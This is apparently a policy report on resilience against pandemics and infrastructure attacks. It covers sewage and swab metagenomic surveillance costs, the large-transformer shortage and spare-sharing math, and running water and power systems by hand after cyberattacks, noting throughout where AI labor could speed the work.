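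Snyder-Beattie's four-part plan sets a target for slower germs. By the end of 2027, a network costing less than about $100 million a year should recognize any new germ at least a month before most of the world would have been infected. If infections double every three days, the network would have to recognize the germ when about 0.1% of people have been infected. Half the world would then be infected after 27 days and everyone after about 30, since ten doublings multiply infections by 1,024. Real outbreaks take longer because they slow down near the end, as infected people increasingly meet others who have already had the germ. But with RAND's doubling time of 1.6 days, recognizing the germ at 0.1% would leave only 14 days until half the world had been infected.

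Whether $100 million is enough depends on relative abundance. Using RAND's formula and prices, and assuming that processing takes two days and infections double every three, detection at 0.1% would take about 600 billion sewage reads a day and cost roughly $830 million a year. McLaren and colleagues at Ginkgo Biosecurity and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) found that human viruses were typically 13 times as abundant in pooled airplane sewage at Boston's airport as in the city's own sewage, apparently because airplane waste picks up fewer of the bacteria that live in sewers. If that ratio held everywhere, detection would take 46 billion reads a day and cost about $66 million a year. But the result comes from four days of samples at one airport. An airplane sample also contains waste from far fewer people than a city sample, so it could miss a rare infection.

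Grimm's *Scaling Pathogen Detection with Metagenomics* proposes a cheaper design that would spend $44 million on swabbing travelers at 20 airports, $10 million on airplane sewage at six, and $26 million on hospital and clinic samples that test negative for known germs. He expects the sewage to reveal a new germ before 0.04% of travelers have it, and the swabs before 0.015%. If the $10 million covers one year, it would buy slightly less than one large sequencing run a day at RAND's prices. Even with the 13-fold gain, that would produce about ten sightings of a segment when 0.04% of travelers have the germ, a tenth of RAND's threshold. His design must therefore rely on a lower threshold, a richer sample or an easier kind of search. That may be reasonable, but a lower threshold brings more false alarms.

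Sequencing sewage is not always the best way to find an outbreak. Demarsh, Nascimento de Lima and colleagues (2026), in *Strategies to Improve Detection of Novel Pandemic Pathogens*, modeled a deployed military population and compared environmental sampling with wearable sensors and symptom monitoring. Environmental sampling detected a Covid-like virus fastest, but its lead shrank when the disease spread very easily or made most people visibly ill. Metagenomic sequencing is therefore most valuable against a pathogen that causes few visible symptoms.

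### What existing networks have found

SecureBio's detection group, known until 2026 as the Nucleic Acid Observatory, belongs to a US sewage-sequencing network called CASPER. The network's first large release covers 1,206 samples from 27 sites between December 2023 and December 2025, according to *Deep untargeted wastewater metagenomic sequencing from sewersheds across the USA* (2026). By March 2026 the network had published 1.3 trillion reads and detected measles 21 times, once apparently from a single case among more than a million people, though nobody knows how many cases it missed. By then the group had also collected more than 16,000 nasal swabs in Boston and recovered nearly complete genomes of many common cold viruses from them.

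In 2025 Open Philanthropy gave the group $3.03 million to sequence sewage in three large runs a week, according to the Nucleic Acid Observatory (2025). With the OpenAI Foundation's grant, the group plans to reach 80 billion read pairs a week. That is about an eighth of what RAND's sewage design needs, if each pair counts as one read. SecureBio also tests OpenAI's models for biological risk, and says that a separate team with its own budget does that work.

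The CDC's airport program began in 2021 and passed one million volunteers in January 2026, according to CDC (2026). It reported a new branch of the H3N2 flu virus seven days before anyone else published a sequence of it, according to RTTNews' *1 Mln Air Travelers Participate In CDC Biosurveillance Program* (2026). If infections double every three days, acting a week earlier means acting when a fifth as many people have the virus. But the laboratories test swabs and airplane sewage by PCR for a list of germs that already includes flu, and they sequence only positive samples, so an unknown germ would test negative and not be sequenced. Grimm blames funding rules that restrict the CDC to targeted tests. The CDC's 2027 budget request includes metagenomic surveillance at ports of entry, under the name Biothreat Radar.

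Britain has started with hospitals instead. In January 2025 the UK Health Security Agency (UKHSA) launched a pilot called mSCAPE, which collects sequencing data from laboratories that already use metagenomics to diagnose patients. Guy's and St Thomas' NHS Foundation Trust in London is extending the method to 30 hospital sites with equipment from the British company Oxford Nanopore, according to the trust's *Respiratory Metagenomics Expansion Programme* (2025). The programme aims to diagnose patients within six hours. Doctors can then choose the right drug sooner, which gives hospitals a reason to keep paying for the sequencing between outbreaks. Because the patients tested have severe respiratory infections, the hospitals would be well placed to identify the germ in RAND's fast scenario but would miss it in the silent one. In a separate project, UKHSA laboratories are using £1.3 million from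 the government's Integrated Security Fund to test ways of detecting more viruses in sewage, according to Healthcare Management's *Wastewater monitoring techniques could catch pandemic threats early*.

Different types of samples can also show different trends in the same outbreak. O'Connor (2026), in *Multimodal genomic surveillance for respiratory pathogens at four U.S. international airports*, reports that flu in airport air rose and fell with flu in travelers' noses and with national figures. Covid, which turned up in 98.3% of the air samples, did not follow this pattern. A test that is almost always positive can't show whether infections are rising.

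### What takes time to build

Each airport has to allow sampling, and each hospital has to agree to hand over leftover swabs, which may require an ethics review and patients' consent. Patel and colleagues suggest that Medicare, the US public insurance program, could pay or require hospitals to take part, but either would need a new federal rule. AI labor could draft the rule and the contracts in a day, but the other side's lawyers would still have to agree to them.

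Flow cells constrain daily sequencing more than sequencers do. The largest maker has sold more than 20,000 sequencers, but RAND's swab design uses 172 flow cells a day, or about 63,000 a year. SecureBio's laboratory can process more than 80 samples a week but has run well below that because flow cells and other supplies cost so much. In ordinary years, cost limits sequencing more than manufacturing capacity does. In an outbreak, every country would order from the same few suppliers at once, so a network would need its own reserve of supplies.

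In 2022 the Pentagon's protection agency judged metagenomic monitoring of the air "not feasible for daily operations". Srikrishna (2024), in *Pentagon Found Daily, Metagenomic Detection of Novel Bioaerosol Threats to Be Cost-Prohibitive*, attributes this to the cost of chemicals, sequencing machines and experts to analyze the data. AI labor mainly reduces the cost of experts. Sequencing has become cheaper, but Convergent Research's *Towards ubiquitous metagenomic sequencing* finds that no existing machine meets its goal of a test that costs under $10 and takes under an hour.

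Software also needs a history of normal samples before it can recognize an abnormal one. A cold virus that circulates every January looks new in the data of a network that started in June. AI can analyze last winter's sewage in minutes, but only if someone collected it then and has sequenced it. Grimm allows two to three years to build up the data and two to four for the analysis.

Steady funding is the part most likely to fail. The CDC's sewage program, which relies mainly on PCR, will run out of money unless Congress provides more, according to the Washington Examiner's *CDC wastewater surveillance funding drying up* (2026). A White House proposal would cut the program's budget from about $125 million to $25 million a year, according to Particle News' *CDC studies find wastewater flags measles early as surveillance funding faces threat*. In Britain, UKHSA has stretched the £38 million for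 all its pathogen genomics work from two years to three. A network that shuts down for a year also misses a year of normal samples.

### False alarms and privacy

In November 2025 SecureBio found mumps in sewage downstream from an international airport. The virus didn't match the strains in circulation or the vaccine used in the United States. It exactly matched a vaccine used abroad, so the likely source was a traveler who had recently been vaccinated. SecureBio could make this match because the vaccine's sequence was in the database, which would not be true of every harmless anomaly.

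If software flagged one read in a billion, RAND's 90 billion sewage reads would produce 90 flags a day. AI review that removed 80% would leave 18 for people to examine. Reviewers can look for segments that keep returning, grow more common, appear in both sewage and swabs, or carry signs of genetic engineering. Grimm also expects AI to predict the shape of the protein a strange sequence encodes and notice, for example, that it resembles the protein flu viruses use to enter cells. Even then, people can't tell from a sequence alone how dangerous a germ is if nobody has fallen ill yet.

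If an engineered pandemic came once in 50 years and the network produced one false alarm a year that experts couldn't quickly dismiss, about 50 in 51 alarms would be false. A government that closed schools each time would soon start ignoring the alarms, so the first response has to be cheap enough to repeat for every one. Laboratories could design a PCR test for the suspicious sequence and run it on thousands of stored samples, since PCR is the quickest method to scale up once the sequence is known.

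A network can also miss a germ without anyone noticing. To check for this, Patel and colleagues propose first adding simulated outbreak reads to real data, then adding harmless viruses to stored samples, then putting them into airplane toilets, and finally measuring how soon the network spots new variants of flu or Covid. AI labor could run the simulations thousands of times, but the other tests need laboratory runs, flights and at least one winter.

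Swabs and sewage contain human DNA as well as germs. Grimm wants federal guidance on removing human sequences before laboratories publish their data, and British researchers keep the more sensitive data in a restricted repository. The CDC's airport samples are anonymous, which protects travelers' privacy but makes it hard to find the person who carried a new germ. RAND's design doesn't depend on finding that person, because it is meant for warning the whole country to put on masks.

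### What a warning is worth

Nine days' warning is enough only if masks are already near the people who need them, since RAND allows a week to hand out equipment. Thirty days is half the time 3M took to double its mask output in 2020, and less than a third of the 100 days in which the G7 hopes to have a vaccine. A country with early warning but no stockpile could still tell people to stay at home and start work on a vaccine sooner, but its essential workers would have to go out unprotected. If a country can afford only masks or sequencing at first, masks are the better purchase, because they also protect against germs that doctors notice without sequencing.

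Officials can shorten the last step, the public alarm, by agreeing in advance on how to respond to each level of evidence. An unknown sequence that appears three days in a row might trigger extra swabs and a new PCR test. If it then becomes more common in both sewage and swabs, employers could move masks from storage to workplaces, which costs little if the alarm is false. Orders to wear masks and stay at home could wait until the PCR test finds the germ in people in several cities. At a doubling time of 1.6 days, the number of people infected would nearly quadruple for every three days that officials spent debating these rules during an outbreak.

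## Spare transformers and other grid equipment

An attack on the power grid can cause damage that lasts for years. A utility may restore power within hours of losing control of its computers, but if it loses several large transformers, it may have to wait for a factory to make new ones.

Power stations usually generate electricity at 10,000 to 25,000 volts. Transformers raise the voltage to hundreds of thousands of volts for transmission, and others lower it near the customers. Raising the voltage tenfold lets a wire carry the same power with a tenth of the current. Losses in the wire rise with the square of the current, so they fall to a hundredth.

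Grid operators normally plan to maintain full service after losing any one transformer. For example, if four 500-megawatt transformers supply a region where demand peaks at 1,400 megawatts, the other three can carry 1,500 megawatts after one fails, which is enough. If two fail, only 1,000 megawatts of capacity remain, and the utility has to cut off 29% of demand at the peak. It would probably black out neighborhoods in turn on every high-demand evening until a replacement arrived.

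A spare from another utility may not fit, because it has to match the site's voltages, power, connections and foundations. Utility Dive cites a count of more than 80,000 transformer types in the US power system, including the small ones on utility poles. That variety is also why manufacturers build most large transformers to order.

### How a factory makes a large transformer

The winding and testing times in the table come from *The Physical Cliff* (Saville, 2026), an essay by the head of a manufacturing software company. The essay gives no measurements to support them. The other times are rough typical values, and some steps overlap.

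| Step | Time | What AI labor can shorten |
|---|---|---|
| Design and the customer's approval | 2–4 months | Most of the drawing and checking |
| Getting steel, copper and parts | Months | The search for suppliers |
| Stacking the core and winding the coils | Weeks | Little |
| Drying the insulation | Days to 2 weeks | Almost nothing |
| Factory tests | 2–4 weeks | The analysis of results |
| Transport | Weeks, longer by sea | Route plans and permits |
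| Installation, oil filling and site tests | 3–6 weeks | The paperwork |

A transformer's core needs grain-oriented electrical steel, whose crystals point the same way so that magnetism passes through with little loss. Only one US company, Cleveland-Cliffs, makes it, and Saville estimates that a new production line takes three to five years. Workers wind the copper coils by hand, with paper between the layers. Damp paper insulates badly, so the factory bakes the assembly under vacuum before adding the oil that insulates and cools the transformer.

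Buyers waited about 50 weeks for a transformer in 2021, according to Wood Mackenzie's *Supply shortages and an inflexible market*, and an average of 128 weeks by the second quarter of 2025. The work of making one has hardly changed, so at least 78 of the 128 weeks, or 61%, are probably spent queuing for factory slots and materials. An AI system that finished a 12-week design instantly would save at most about 9% of the wait. It might save nothing, because engineers can finish the design while the order is in the queue.

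### Lead times and prices in 2026

Saville puts the wait for a transformer in early 2026 at 128 to 144 weeks. Power Magazine's *Transformers in 2026* traces those numbers to Wood Mackenzie's 2025 survey, which found average waits of 128 weeks for power transformers and 144 weeks for the step-up units at power stations. The survey groups transformers by type rather than voltage, as Wood Mackenzie's *Making the connection* (2025) notes, so the averages may hide longer waits for the largest ones.

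Newer figures are higher. In January the chief executive of Hitachi Energy, the world's biggest transformer maker, put waits at up to 40 months, or about 173 weeks, in S&P Global's *No peak demand in sight for booming power grid demand* (2026). In July the lender CoBank found waits of three or four years for some grid equipment, according to National Law Review's *The Grid's Bottleneck Isn't Just Money. It's Materials*. In November European grid operators reported waits that were generally more than 36 months for transformers of 245,000 to 420,000 volts, and more than four years for some special types, according to Chen Li's *Industry Opportunities In Global Power Grid Construction*. Planners should therefore allow three to four years for the largest units. As recently as 2024, a draft of *Addressing the Critical Shortage of Power Transformers* by NIAC, the council that advises the US president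 on infrastructure, treated 120 weeks as the extreme.

Patrick Tarver, a transformer broker, told Power Magazine that there is no shortage. He claims he can deliver a standard substation transformer within 12 to 14 months of the customer approving the drawings, and blames utilities for buying only from familiar manufacturers on approved lists. He profits if buyers believe him, but his figure is close to the normal wait in 2021, which a factory with a short queue should manage. A utility could test his claim by asking for a contract with a penalty for late delivery. If he is right, approving more suppliers would save more time than any AI tool, without a new factory.

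Wood Mackenzie found that power transformer prices had risen 77% since 2019. Chen Li cites a US Congressional Research Service report that puts the rise between 2020 and 2024 at about 40% after inflation. The two figures roughly agree, since overall US prices also rose by about a quarter. Transformer and switchgear prices rose only 1–3% in 2025, according to Power Peak Digest.

### Competition from data centers

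Saville estimates that a 100-megawatt data center campus needs two to four large transformers at its substation and 20 to 50 medium-sized ones inside. It also needs switchgear (the breakers and switches that control circuits and disconnect them in a fault) and the same specialist crews that utilities hire to install this equipment.

In November 2026, Yury Dvorkin and Boyu Yao of Johns Hopkins University forecast that if demand stays high, the United States will be almost 15% short of transformers and 30% short of other critical grid equipment by 2030 (Tuddenham, 2026, *JPMorgan pegs the U.S. grid fix at $1 trillion*). Data centers could account for up to two-thirds of the shortfall, so without them the transformer gap might be about 5%. A trade disruption would widen the transformer gap to about 25%. With modest growth in demand, there would be enough transformers, but other equipment would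 still be about 16% short.

A factory that makes 100 transformers a year and has 250 orders waiting will deliver a new order in two and a half years. If data centers push new orders to 120 a year, the queue grows by 20 transformers, or 2.4 months of work, every year. A utility that orders a year late then gets its transformer more than 14 months late. A buyer who pays more may also take its place in the queue. Dvorkin expects manufacturers to serve whoever pays the highest premium, and he says households end up paying that premium through their electricity bills (Trapnell, 2026, *US power grid faces looming crisis over energy roadblock*).

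Building data centers off the grid would not solve this, because RAND's *Supply Chain Vulnerabilities May Worsen Critical Electrical Equipment Bottlenecks* finds that on-site power plants need many of the same parts. A fall in AI investment could help. Hitachi's *Developing resilient clean energy supply chains* (2026) reports that nearly half of the US data centers planned for 2026 are likely to be late or cancelled. A utility with money ready could take over these projects' factory slots if the manufacturer had not yet started on a design that only suits the data center.

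### Whether an attacker could destroy transformers

Hackers have cut off power in Ukraine without destroying any large transformers. In December 2015 they opened breakers at dozens of substations, and about 225,000 customers lost power for up to six hours, until crews closed the breakers by hand. A year later, malware called Industroyer blacked out part of Kyiv for about an hour. It included a tool meant to disable protective relays, the devices that disconnect equipment during a fault, but the tool failed. The security company Dragos later argued that the attackers wanted operators to restore power without this protection, so that the equipment would be damaged.

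An attacker can wreck some heavy machines just by sending them commands. In a 2007 test at Idaho National Laboratory, researchers repeatedly reconnected a 27-ton diesel generator out of step with the grid, and it shook apart within minutes. A transformer has few moving parts, so to wreck one an attacker would have to overheat it or let a short circuit run through it.

Overheating usually damages a transformer slowly. Its insulating paper ages about twice as fast for every 6°C of extra heat. If an attacker switched off the cooling fans and the coils ran 30°C too hot, the paper would age 32 times as fast (2⁵), so a day would use up about a month of the transformer's life. Much higher temperatures can destroy it within hours, but heat and gas sensors wired directly to the breaker should disconnect it first. An attacker would therefore have to defeat the protection at each substation, and the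 settings differ from site to site. AI labor makes it easier to study many sites at once, which is the best reason to take the threat more seriously than the record suggests. But AISI's tests of AI attackers have mostly involved office networks, so they are a poor guide to how well AI would defeat substation protection.

Gunfire and missile attacks have already damaged grid equipment. In April 2013 gunmen damaged 17 transformers at a substation near San Jose, California, by puncturing their radiators, which drained the cooling oil. Operators rerouted the power, and repairs took 27 days. In December 2022 gunfire at two substations in Moore County, North Carolina, cut off about 45,000 customers for up to four days. By the spring of 2023, Russian attacks had damaged or destroyed 42 of the 94 most important high-voltage transformers in the territory that Ukraine controlled, according to the United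 Nations Development Programme. Ukraine kept its grid running with rolling blackouts, repairs, imported electricity and donated equipment. Many European spares did not fit, because Ukraine's main lines run at 330,000 and 750,000 volts and most of its neighbors use 220,000 and 400,000. Lithuania, which also uses 330,000 volts, sent transformers.

Storms on the sun can do similar damage by driving currents through long power lines. In 1989 one of these storms ruined a transformer at the Salem nuclear plant in New Jersey. The plant replaced it in about six weeks because a suitable spare was available from a cancelled power station.

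Spares are worth buying even if a destructive cyberattack is unlikely, since the same spare can replace a transformer lost to gunfire or a solar storm. Protecting generators may be just as worthwhile, because the Idaho test destroyed one and RAND ranks turbines and other generating equipment as more exposed to supply disruptions than transmission equipment.

### How many spares a group of utilities needs

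Suppose four utilities each own 100 interchangeable transformers, and 0.5% of them fail each year. The group of 400 loses two a year on average and orders a replacement after each failure. With a lead time of 2.5 years, it should expect m = 5 failures before the first replacement arrives. If failures are independent, the chance of exactly k failures in that time is:

P(k) = mᵏ × e⁻ᵐ / k!

The chances from zero to eight add up to 93%, and those from zero to nine add up to 97%. The group therefore needs nine spares, counting those on order, for at least a 95% chance of always having one available.

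| Lead time | Expected failures | Spares needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 2 | 5 |
| 2.5 years | 5 | 9 |
| 4 years | 8 | 13 |

If the utilities did not share, each would need four spares, or 16 in all, to give the same 95% chance that none of them runs out. AI labor can help by spotting early signs of trouble in oil samples and sensor readings. If this prevented half the failures, the group would need five spares instead of nine, the same reduction as halving the lead time would give.

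Nine spares would not be enough for an attack. On an average day five of them are still on order, so only about four are in the warehouse. If an attacker destroyed ten transformers, six sites would have to wait, some for up to two and a half years.

The group can cover this cheaply by buying early. If each transformer lasts 40 years, the group has to replace ten a year anyway. Ordering each year's ten a year ahead keeps ten more in the warehouse at all times. At an assumed $6 million each, the extra ten would tie up $60 million, which costs $2.4 million a year in interest at 4%, plus storage. The group still has to wait through the queue once for the extra ten, so transformers ordered in January 2027 would arrive in mid-2029 at the earliest.

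### Other ways to shorten the wait

US utilities already share some spares. Members of the Spare Transformer Equipment Program, which the industry set up after the September 11 attacks, agree to sell spares to one another after a terrorist attack if the president declares an emergency. The company Grid Assurance also stores transformers for subscribing utilities. Small utilities have the most to gain from sharing, since GAO's *Electricity Grid* (2023) found that the cost of buying and moving large transformers stops some utilities from keeping any spares.

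**A government reserve** could serve utilities that belong to no pool. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Unnoticed Component That Could Cripple America's Grid* recommends a modest federal stockpile of standardized transformers. Utility Dive reports that the president's infrastructure council instead proposed a "virtual reserve", in which the government promises to buy transformers if orders from utilities fall. Manufacturers could then expand with less fear of a slump. But the government would buy nothing while demand stays high, so this plan would stockpile no spares before the shortage ends.

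**Standard designs** reduce the number of spares needed in every other kind of reserve, because one spare can then serve many sites. They may be somewhat less efficient, and utilities would have to agree on them. AI labor is well suited to comparing the records of thousands of substations, finding which could accept a common model, and drafting the changes to connections and relay settings. Utilities could do this while they wait for the equipment they have ordered.

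Smaller transformers are easier to move. Grid power travels in three phases, and three single-phase transformers can do the work of one large three-phase unit. In 2012 the Department of Homeland Security and its partners drove three single-phase transformers from St. Louis to Houston, installed them and had them running in less than a week. The utility had prepared the site, so repairs after a surprise attack would probably take longer. A group of three also needs only one single-phase spare, which is about a third the size of a three-phase spare.

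A mobile substation, which carries a transformer and switchgear on trailers, can be working within a day or two. Most are too small to replace a large transformer, but one could power a hospital and a waterworks. Between emergencies, utilities also use them during maintenance.

Protective devices take months to install instead of years. Walls around radiators would have stopped many of the shots in California, and Ukraine has built concrete shelters against drones. To guard against hackers, a utility can check that its heat and gas sensors trip the breaker directly and that nobody can change their settings over the network.

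New factories will help late in the decade. Siemens Energy expects its plant in Charlotte, North Carolina, to start production in early 2027, and Hitachi Energy plans to finish a larger one in Virginia by 2028. In September 2026 Hitachi Energy announced a $528 million plant in Mississippi that will start production in 2029. *Europe's Power Grid Challenge* (Daemers, 2026) gives three to four years for adding capacity, which fits the Mississippi schedule. The new plants will also compete for electrical steel and trained winders, though robots may eventually replace the winders.

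Until then the United States depends on foreign factories. Wood Mackenzie expected imports to make up 80% of US power transformer supply in 2025, according to T&D World's *Report Warns of Worsening Transformer Shortages Amid Rising U.S. Power Demand*. In August 2026 the White House declared a national emergency over the threat from foreign-made grid equipment. Import limits could keep out tampered equipment, but they would also lengthen the wait for other equipment. After an attack, the government could use the Defense Production Act to make US factories fill urgent orders first. It has no such power over a factory in South Korea, so it would have to negotiate for earlier delivery. It would do better to sign that contract before an attack.

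## Running power and water systems by hand and off the network

If an attacker takes over a city's control computers but leaves its pumps intact, operators can restore water as soon as they can run the pumps without the computers. On July 26 and 27, 2026, attackers hit more than 30 community water systems in Minnesota. In Braham, they shut down the city's well and treatment plant until operators restored service. Plymouth, South St. Paul and Maple Plain lost automatic controls or communications but kept running by hand, according to WaterWorld's *Cyberattacks targeting U.S. water systems prompt renewed focus on utility cybersecurity*.

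A manual fallback is a tested way to run a system by hand when its operators cannot trust its computers. A utility can combine it with isolation, the ability to cut vital equipment off from every other network and keep it running. The utility can also add engineered protection, a physical limit that holds whatever commands the computers send. AI labor can do much of the planning, but people still have to install the devices and practice the procedures.

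### Physical limits that an attacker can't switch off

In a relief valve, a spring holds a disc over an opening in the pipe. The valve opens when the water pressure times the area of the disc exceeds the force of the spring. If the spring pushes with 2,000 newtons on a disc of 20 square centimeters, the valve opens at 10 bar, about ten times atmospheric pressure. The valve has no processor or network connection, so an attacker overseas cannot log in to it. To change the pressure at which it opens, someone has to go to the valve with a wrench.

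The US government has promoted this approach, called cyber-informed engineering, under a national strategy since 2022. The Department of Energy's *Engineering a Cyber-Informed Energy Infrastructure* (2024) describes it as using "deterministic controls" to reduce the damage a cyberattack can do. These controls respond the same way every time, whatever instructions the computers send.

Engineers can calculate how slowly a valve needs to close. If it slams shut, the pressure behind it surges by the water's density times its speed times the speed of a pressure wave in the pipe. For water moving at 1.5 meters a second and a wave speed of 1,000 meters a second, the surge is 15 bar, enough to burst many water mains. In a pipe 5 kilometers long, the wave takes 10 seconds to reach the far end and return. If the valve takes longer than that to close, the surge is about 15 × 10/T bar, where T is the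 closing time in seconds. Gears that make the valve take at least 60 seconds to close would limit the surge to about 2.5 bar.

| Device | How it works | What an attacker can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Relief valve | A spring gives way at a set pressure | Make it open and waste water |
| Slow gearing on a valve | The valve can't close quickly | Close it slowly and cut off the water |
| Time-delay relay on a pump | The motor can't restart for, say, 15 minutes | Keep the pump off |
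| Mechanical governor on a turbine | Spinning weights swing outward as speed rises and shut off the steam | Stop the turbine |
| Hard-wired trip | A heat or pressure switch cuts the power directly, with no program in between | Stop the machine |
| Small dosing pump | The pump can't add more than, say, twice the normal chlorine | Stop the chlorine |

These devices prevent damage, but an attacker can still stop the service, so a utility also needs people who can restore it by hand. In the July attacks, some water systems lost pressure, which can let untreated groundwater seep into pipes. A relief valve doesn't help when pressure is too low. Physical limits also restrict operators, who might need to add more chlorine after a flood.

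A safety system that runs on software doesn't give the same protection. Mondaq's *Rising Cyberattacks On U.S. Water Infrastructure* (2026) summarizes an advisory from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) about attackers who disabled shutdown and alarm logic in controllers and falsified operators' displays. In 2017, malware called Triton targeted the computers meant to shut down a Saudi petrochemical plant in an emergency. Those computers had a physical key switch, and staff had left it in the position that accepts new programs.

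The FBI's *Malicious Cyber Actors Targeting Water and Wastewater Sector Internet-Facing Programmable Logic Controllers* (2026) therefore advises utilities to keep such switches in the "run" position. Staff can do this in minutes without buying anything. They should check the program first, because the switch also preserves any changes an attacker has already made.

In New Hampshire Bulletin's *Cyber threats an immense and global challenge for NH’s water suppliers* (2026), Joshua Corman, who runs a nonprofit that helps utilities prepare for attacks, recommends pressure valves and time-delay devices, which he says can cost less than cybersecurity protection. That is plausible for a small utility with a few pumps, but he gives no prices and has an interest in promoting the devices.

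### How long companies have run by hand

The attackers who caused Ukraine's six-hour blackout in December 2015 had been inside the networks of three power companies for months. Besides opening breakers, they wiped computers, switched off backup power at control centers and flooded a call center so that customers couldn't report outages. At some substations they overwrote the software in the devices that carried commands to the breakers, so operators couldn't close the breakers remotely and crews had to drive out to close them. More than two months later, the control centers were still not fully working, so staff were still running parts of the system by hand.

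The companies recovered quickly because they still had breakers that people could operate on site and crews who knew how. A utility that has automated its substations and cut its field staff might take longer.

On March 19, 2019, the Norwegian aluminum maker Norsk Hydro lost its computers to ransomware, which locks files until the victim pays. The company refused to pay. It disconnected its plants from one another and switched many to manual work, and some retired employees came back to help. Its smelters kept running close to normal, but the division that presses aluminum into parts such as window frames depended more on computers and fell to about half its usual output in the first days.

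Hydro put the cost of the first week at 300 to 350 million kroner (about $35 million to $41 million) and the total for the first half of 2019 at 550 to 650 million kroner. The first week accounted for about half of the loss. A factory can prepare for that week by storing orders and machine settings on paper or on an offline computer.

Ransomware disabled the control system of the water plant in Minot, North Dakota, on March 14, 2026. Operators read gauges by hand for 16 hours, and the plant kept supplying water to about 80,000 people, according to National Law Review's *Water Treatment Facility Downed with Ransomware Attack* (2026). Setting up a new server took more than two weeks.

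The July 2026 attacks tested manual operation at many utilities at once. Officials had counted incidents in at least 12 states by September, and the US government tentatively blamed Iran. The attackers mostly changed the passwords and network addresses of internet-exposed controllers, so operators could not monitor or control their equipment. The FBI found that the harm depended partly on whether a utility could switch to manual operation, and also on the controller's model and what it controlled.

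Some towns had little time to switch to manual operation. National Law Review's *Cyber-Attack Downs More Than 30 Water Utilities Simultaneously* (2026) reports that some Minnesota communities asked residents to use less water because they had little stored. Parts of Clayton County, Georgia, temporarily lost water, but the Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Georgia water systems were hacked. Were minicomputers the way in?* (2026) reports that investigators had not yet established the cause. These cases are good evidence that manual operation works when attackers lock operators out, but weaker evidence that it works when attackers try to wreck pumps, which few seem to have attempted in July.

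### Three months without outside connections

Governments now ask utilities to prepare for much longer disruptions. In *CI Fortify* (2025), the Australian Signals Directorate, a cyber intelligence agency, asks operators to aim to run vital systems for three months without any connection to the internet or other networks, and to be able to rebuild those systems completely. In May 2026 CISA gave US operators similar advice, calling for safe isolated operation "for weeks to months", according to Cybersecurity Dive. CISA tells operators to assume that in a conflict, phone, internet and supplier connections will be unreliable and attackers will already have some access to the control network.

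The Australian Signals Directorate's *CI Fortify* (2026), a July guide written with agencies in other countries, explains how to run these systems off the network. It distinguishes isolation from physical separation, in which the control network shares no working equipment with other networks. Without separation, a plant that unplugs its internet cable may find that its operators can't log in because a server at city hall checks their passwords. The guide lists clocks, backups and file storage as other services that plants often share with offices. It also says that other networks should have no control over a plant's backup power, which the attackers in Ukraine switched off.

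The guide recommends disconnecting in stages as the danger grows. In its example, an invented electricity company first blocks remote workers, then remote access from inside its own buildings. It next cuts the links between offices and control systems, then the less important links to other control systems, and finally isolates its vital systems completely. The company should decide in advance what would trigger each stage and keep a copy of the plan on paper. The agencies also recommend disconnecting all vital systems in the same test, because testing one at a time can miss dependencies between them.

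In 2021, attackers broke into the office network of Colonial Pipeline, which runs the largest US fuel pipeline, and the company shut down the pipeline as a precaution. Fuel shortages on the East Coast lasted about a week. If the company had known it could run the pipeline safely without its office computers, it might have kept some fuel moving.

### A procedure for one waterworks

Idaho National Laboratory, which ran the generator test, has a four-phase method called consequence-driven cyber-informed engineering. The lab assumes that a skilled attacker who targets a network "can and will" get in, so engineers start by ranking events by how much harm they would do. Then they map the systems involved, work out how an attacker could cause the worst events, and choose protections. *CCE Phase 4* (Miller and Freeman, 2020) covers the protections. The first three steps below follow this method,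 and the rest draw on government advice for operating by hand.

1. **Choose what must not fail.** The city puts burnt-out main pumps above a crashed billing system, because new pumps take a year to make. It lists the customers who need water most, such as the hospital, which uses it to sterilize instruments and fight fires. CISA's acting director, Nick Andersen, notes that water systems, unlike power companies, aren't designed to supply one customer ahead of another, so the hospital may also need its own tank.
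2. **Trace how an attacker could cause harm.** Engineers look for commands that could burst a main or burn out a motor, such as starting and stopping a pump every few seconds. They also list the controllers that an attacker would have to reach.
3. **Add a physical limit.** The city fits a relay that makes each pump wait 15 minutes before restarting. An attacker could then start a pump at most four times an hour.
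4. **Write the manual procedure.** It says which switch to turn, in what order, and what the gauge should read afterwards. A worker who has never visited the site should be able to follow it from paper.
5. **Staff it.** Suppose the town uses 500 cubic meters of water an hour and its tanks hold 3,000. Someone has to be running the pumps within six hours, or nine if residents cut their use by a third.
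6. **Drill it.** If a tenth of the staff leave each year, 41% of the people who took part in a drill will be gone after five years. CISA's *Primary Mitigations to Reduce Cyber Threats to Operational Technology* recommends routine testing of manual controls and backup systems.
7. **Test reconnection.** Before going back to automatic control, staff compare each controller's program with a copy they trust and check that their backups contain no malicious changes. A power company also has to bring separated parts of its grid into step before joining them, since connecting machines out of step is what destroyed the generator in Idaho.

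Keeping one person at each of six pumping stations around the clock would take about 25 workers on 40-hour weeks (6 × 168/40). If the tanks are large enough for two people on shift to drive around all six stations every six hours instead, nine workers would be enough. A city could therefore reduce the staff it needs by building larger tanks.

### What takes time and what AI can shorten

Idaho National Laboratory's *CCE Phase 1* (2023) calls its method a considerable undertaking. The United States has about 152,000 public drinking water systems, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *How Hackers Attack Municipal Water Systems* (2026), and many have small staffs. If each needed two weeks of an engineer's time, 1,000 engineers would take more than six years to reach them all. AI labor can do much of that work. It can read network settings and old drawings to map connections, simulate the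 effects of hostile commands, draft procedures and invent drill scenarios.

Technicians still have to visit sites to find every modem connected to a controller. In July, CISA saw attacks on more than 100 exposed water systems, often through controllers wired directly to a cellular modem, and found that many operators did not know their controllers were exposed (CPO Magazine, 2026). A contractor may have installed the modem years ago without adding it to any drawing. Automated scans can find some of these devices from outside, and researchers at Georgia Tech, for example, found thousands of exposed controllers around the world. But a scan may miss a modem that accepts connections only from the contractor's own network, so a technician has to open the cabinets. At three sites a day, checking a utility with 60 sites would take 20 working days.

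A utility that waits to record its manual methods can lose them. A worker who ran the plant before it was automated may remember that one valve sticks in winter or that the pumps must start in a certain order. AI can turn a recorded interview with that worker into a draft procedure within an hour, but the worker has to be alive and willing to talk. Staff then have to try the procedure on the real equipment.

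Some plants never had a manual mode. Their valves may have motors but no handwheels, and their pumps may start only on a controller's command. The utility can often add a handwheel or a local switch, but that may require shutting down the equipment, so the work waits for a maintenance window. Some machines also need adjusting faster than a person can manage, so their backup has to be a spare controller kept off the network.

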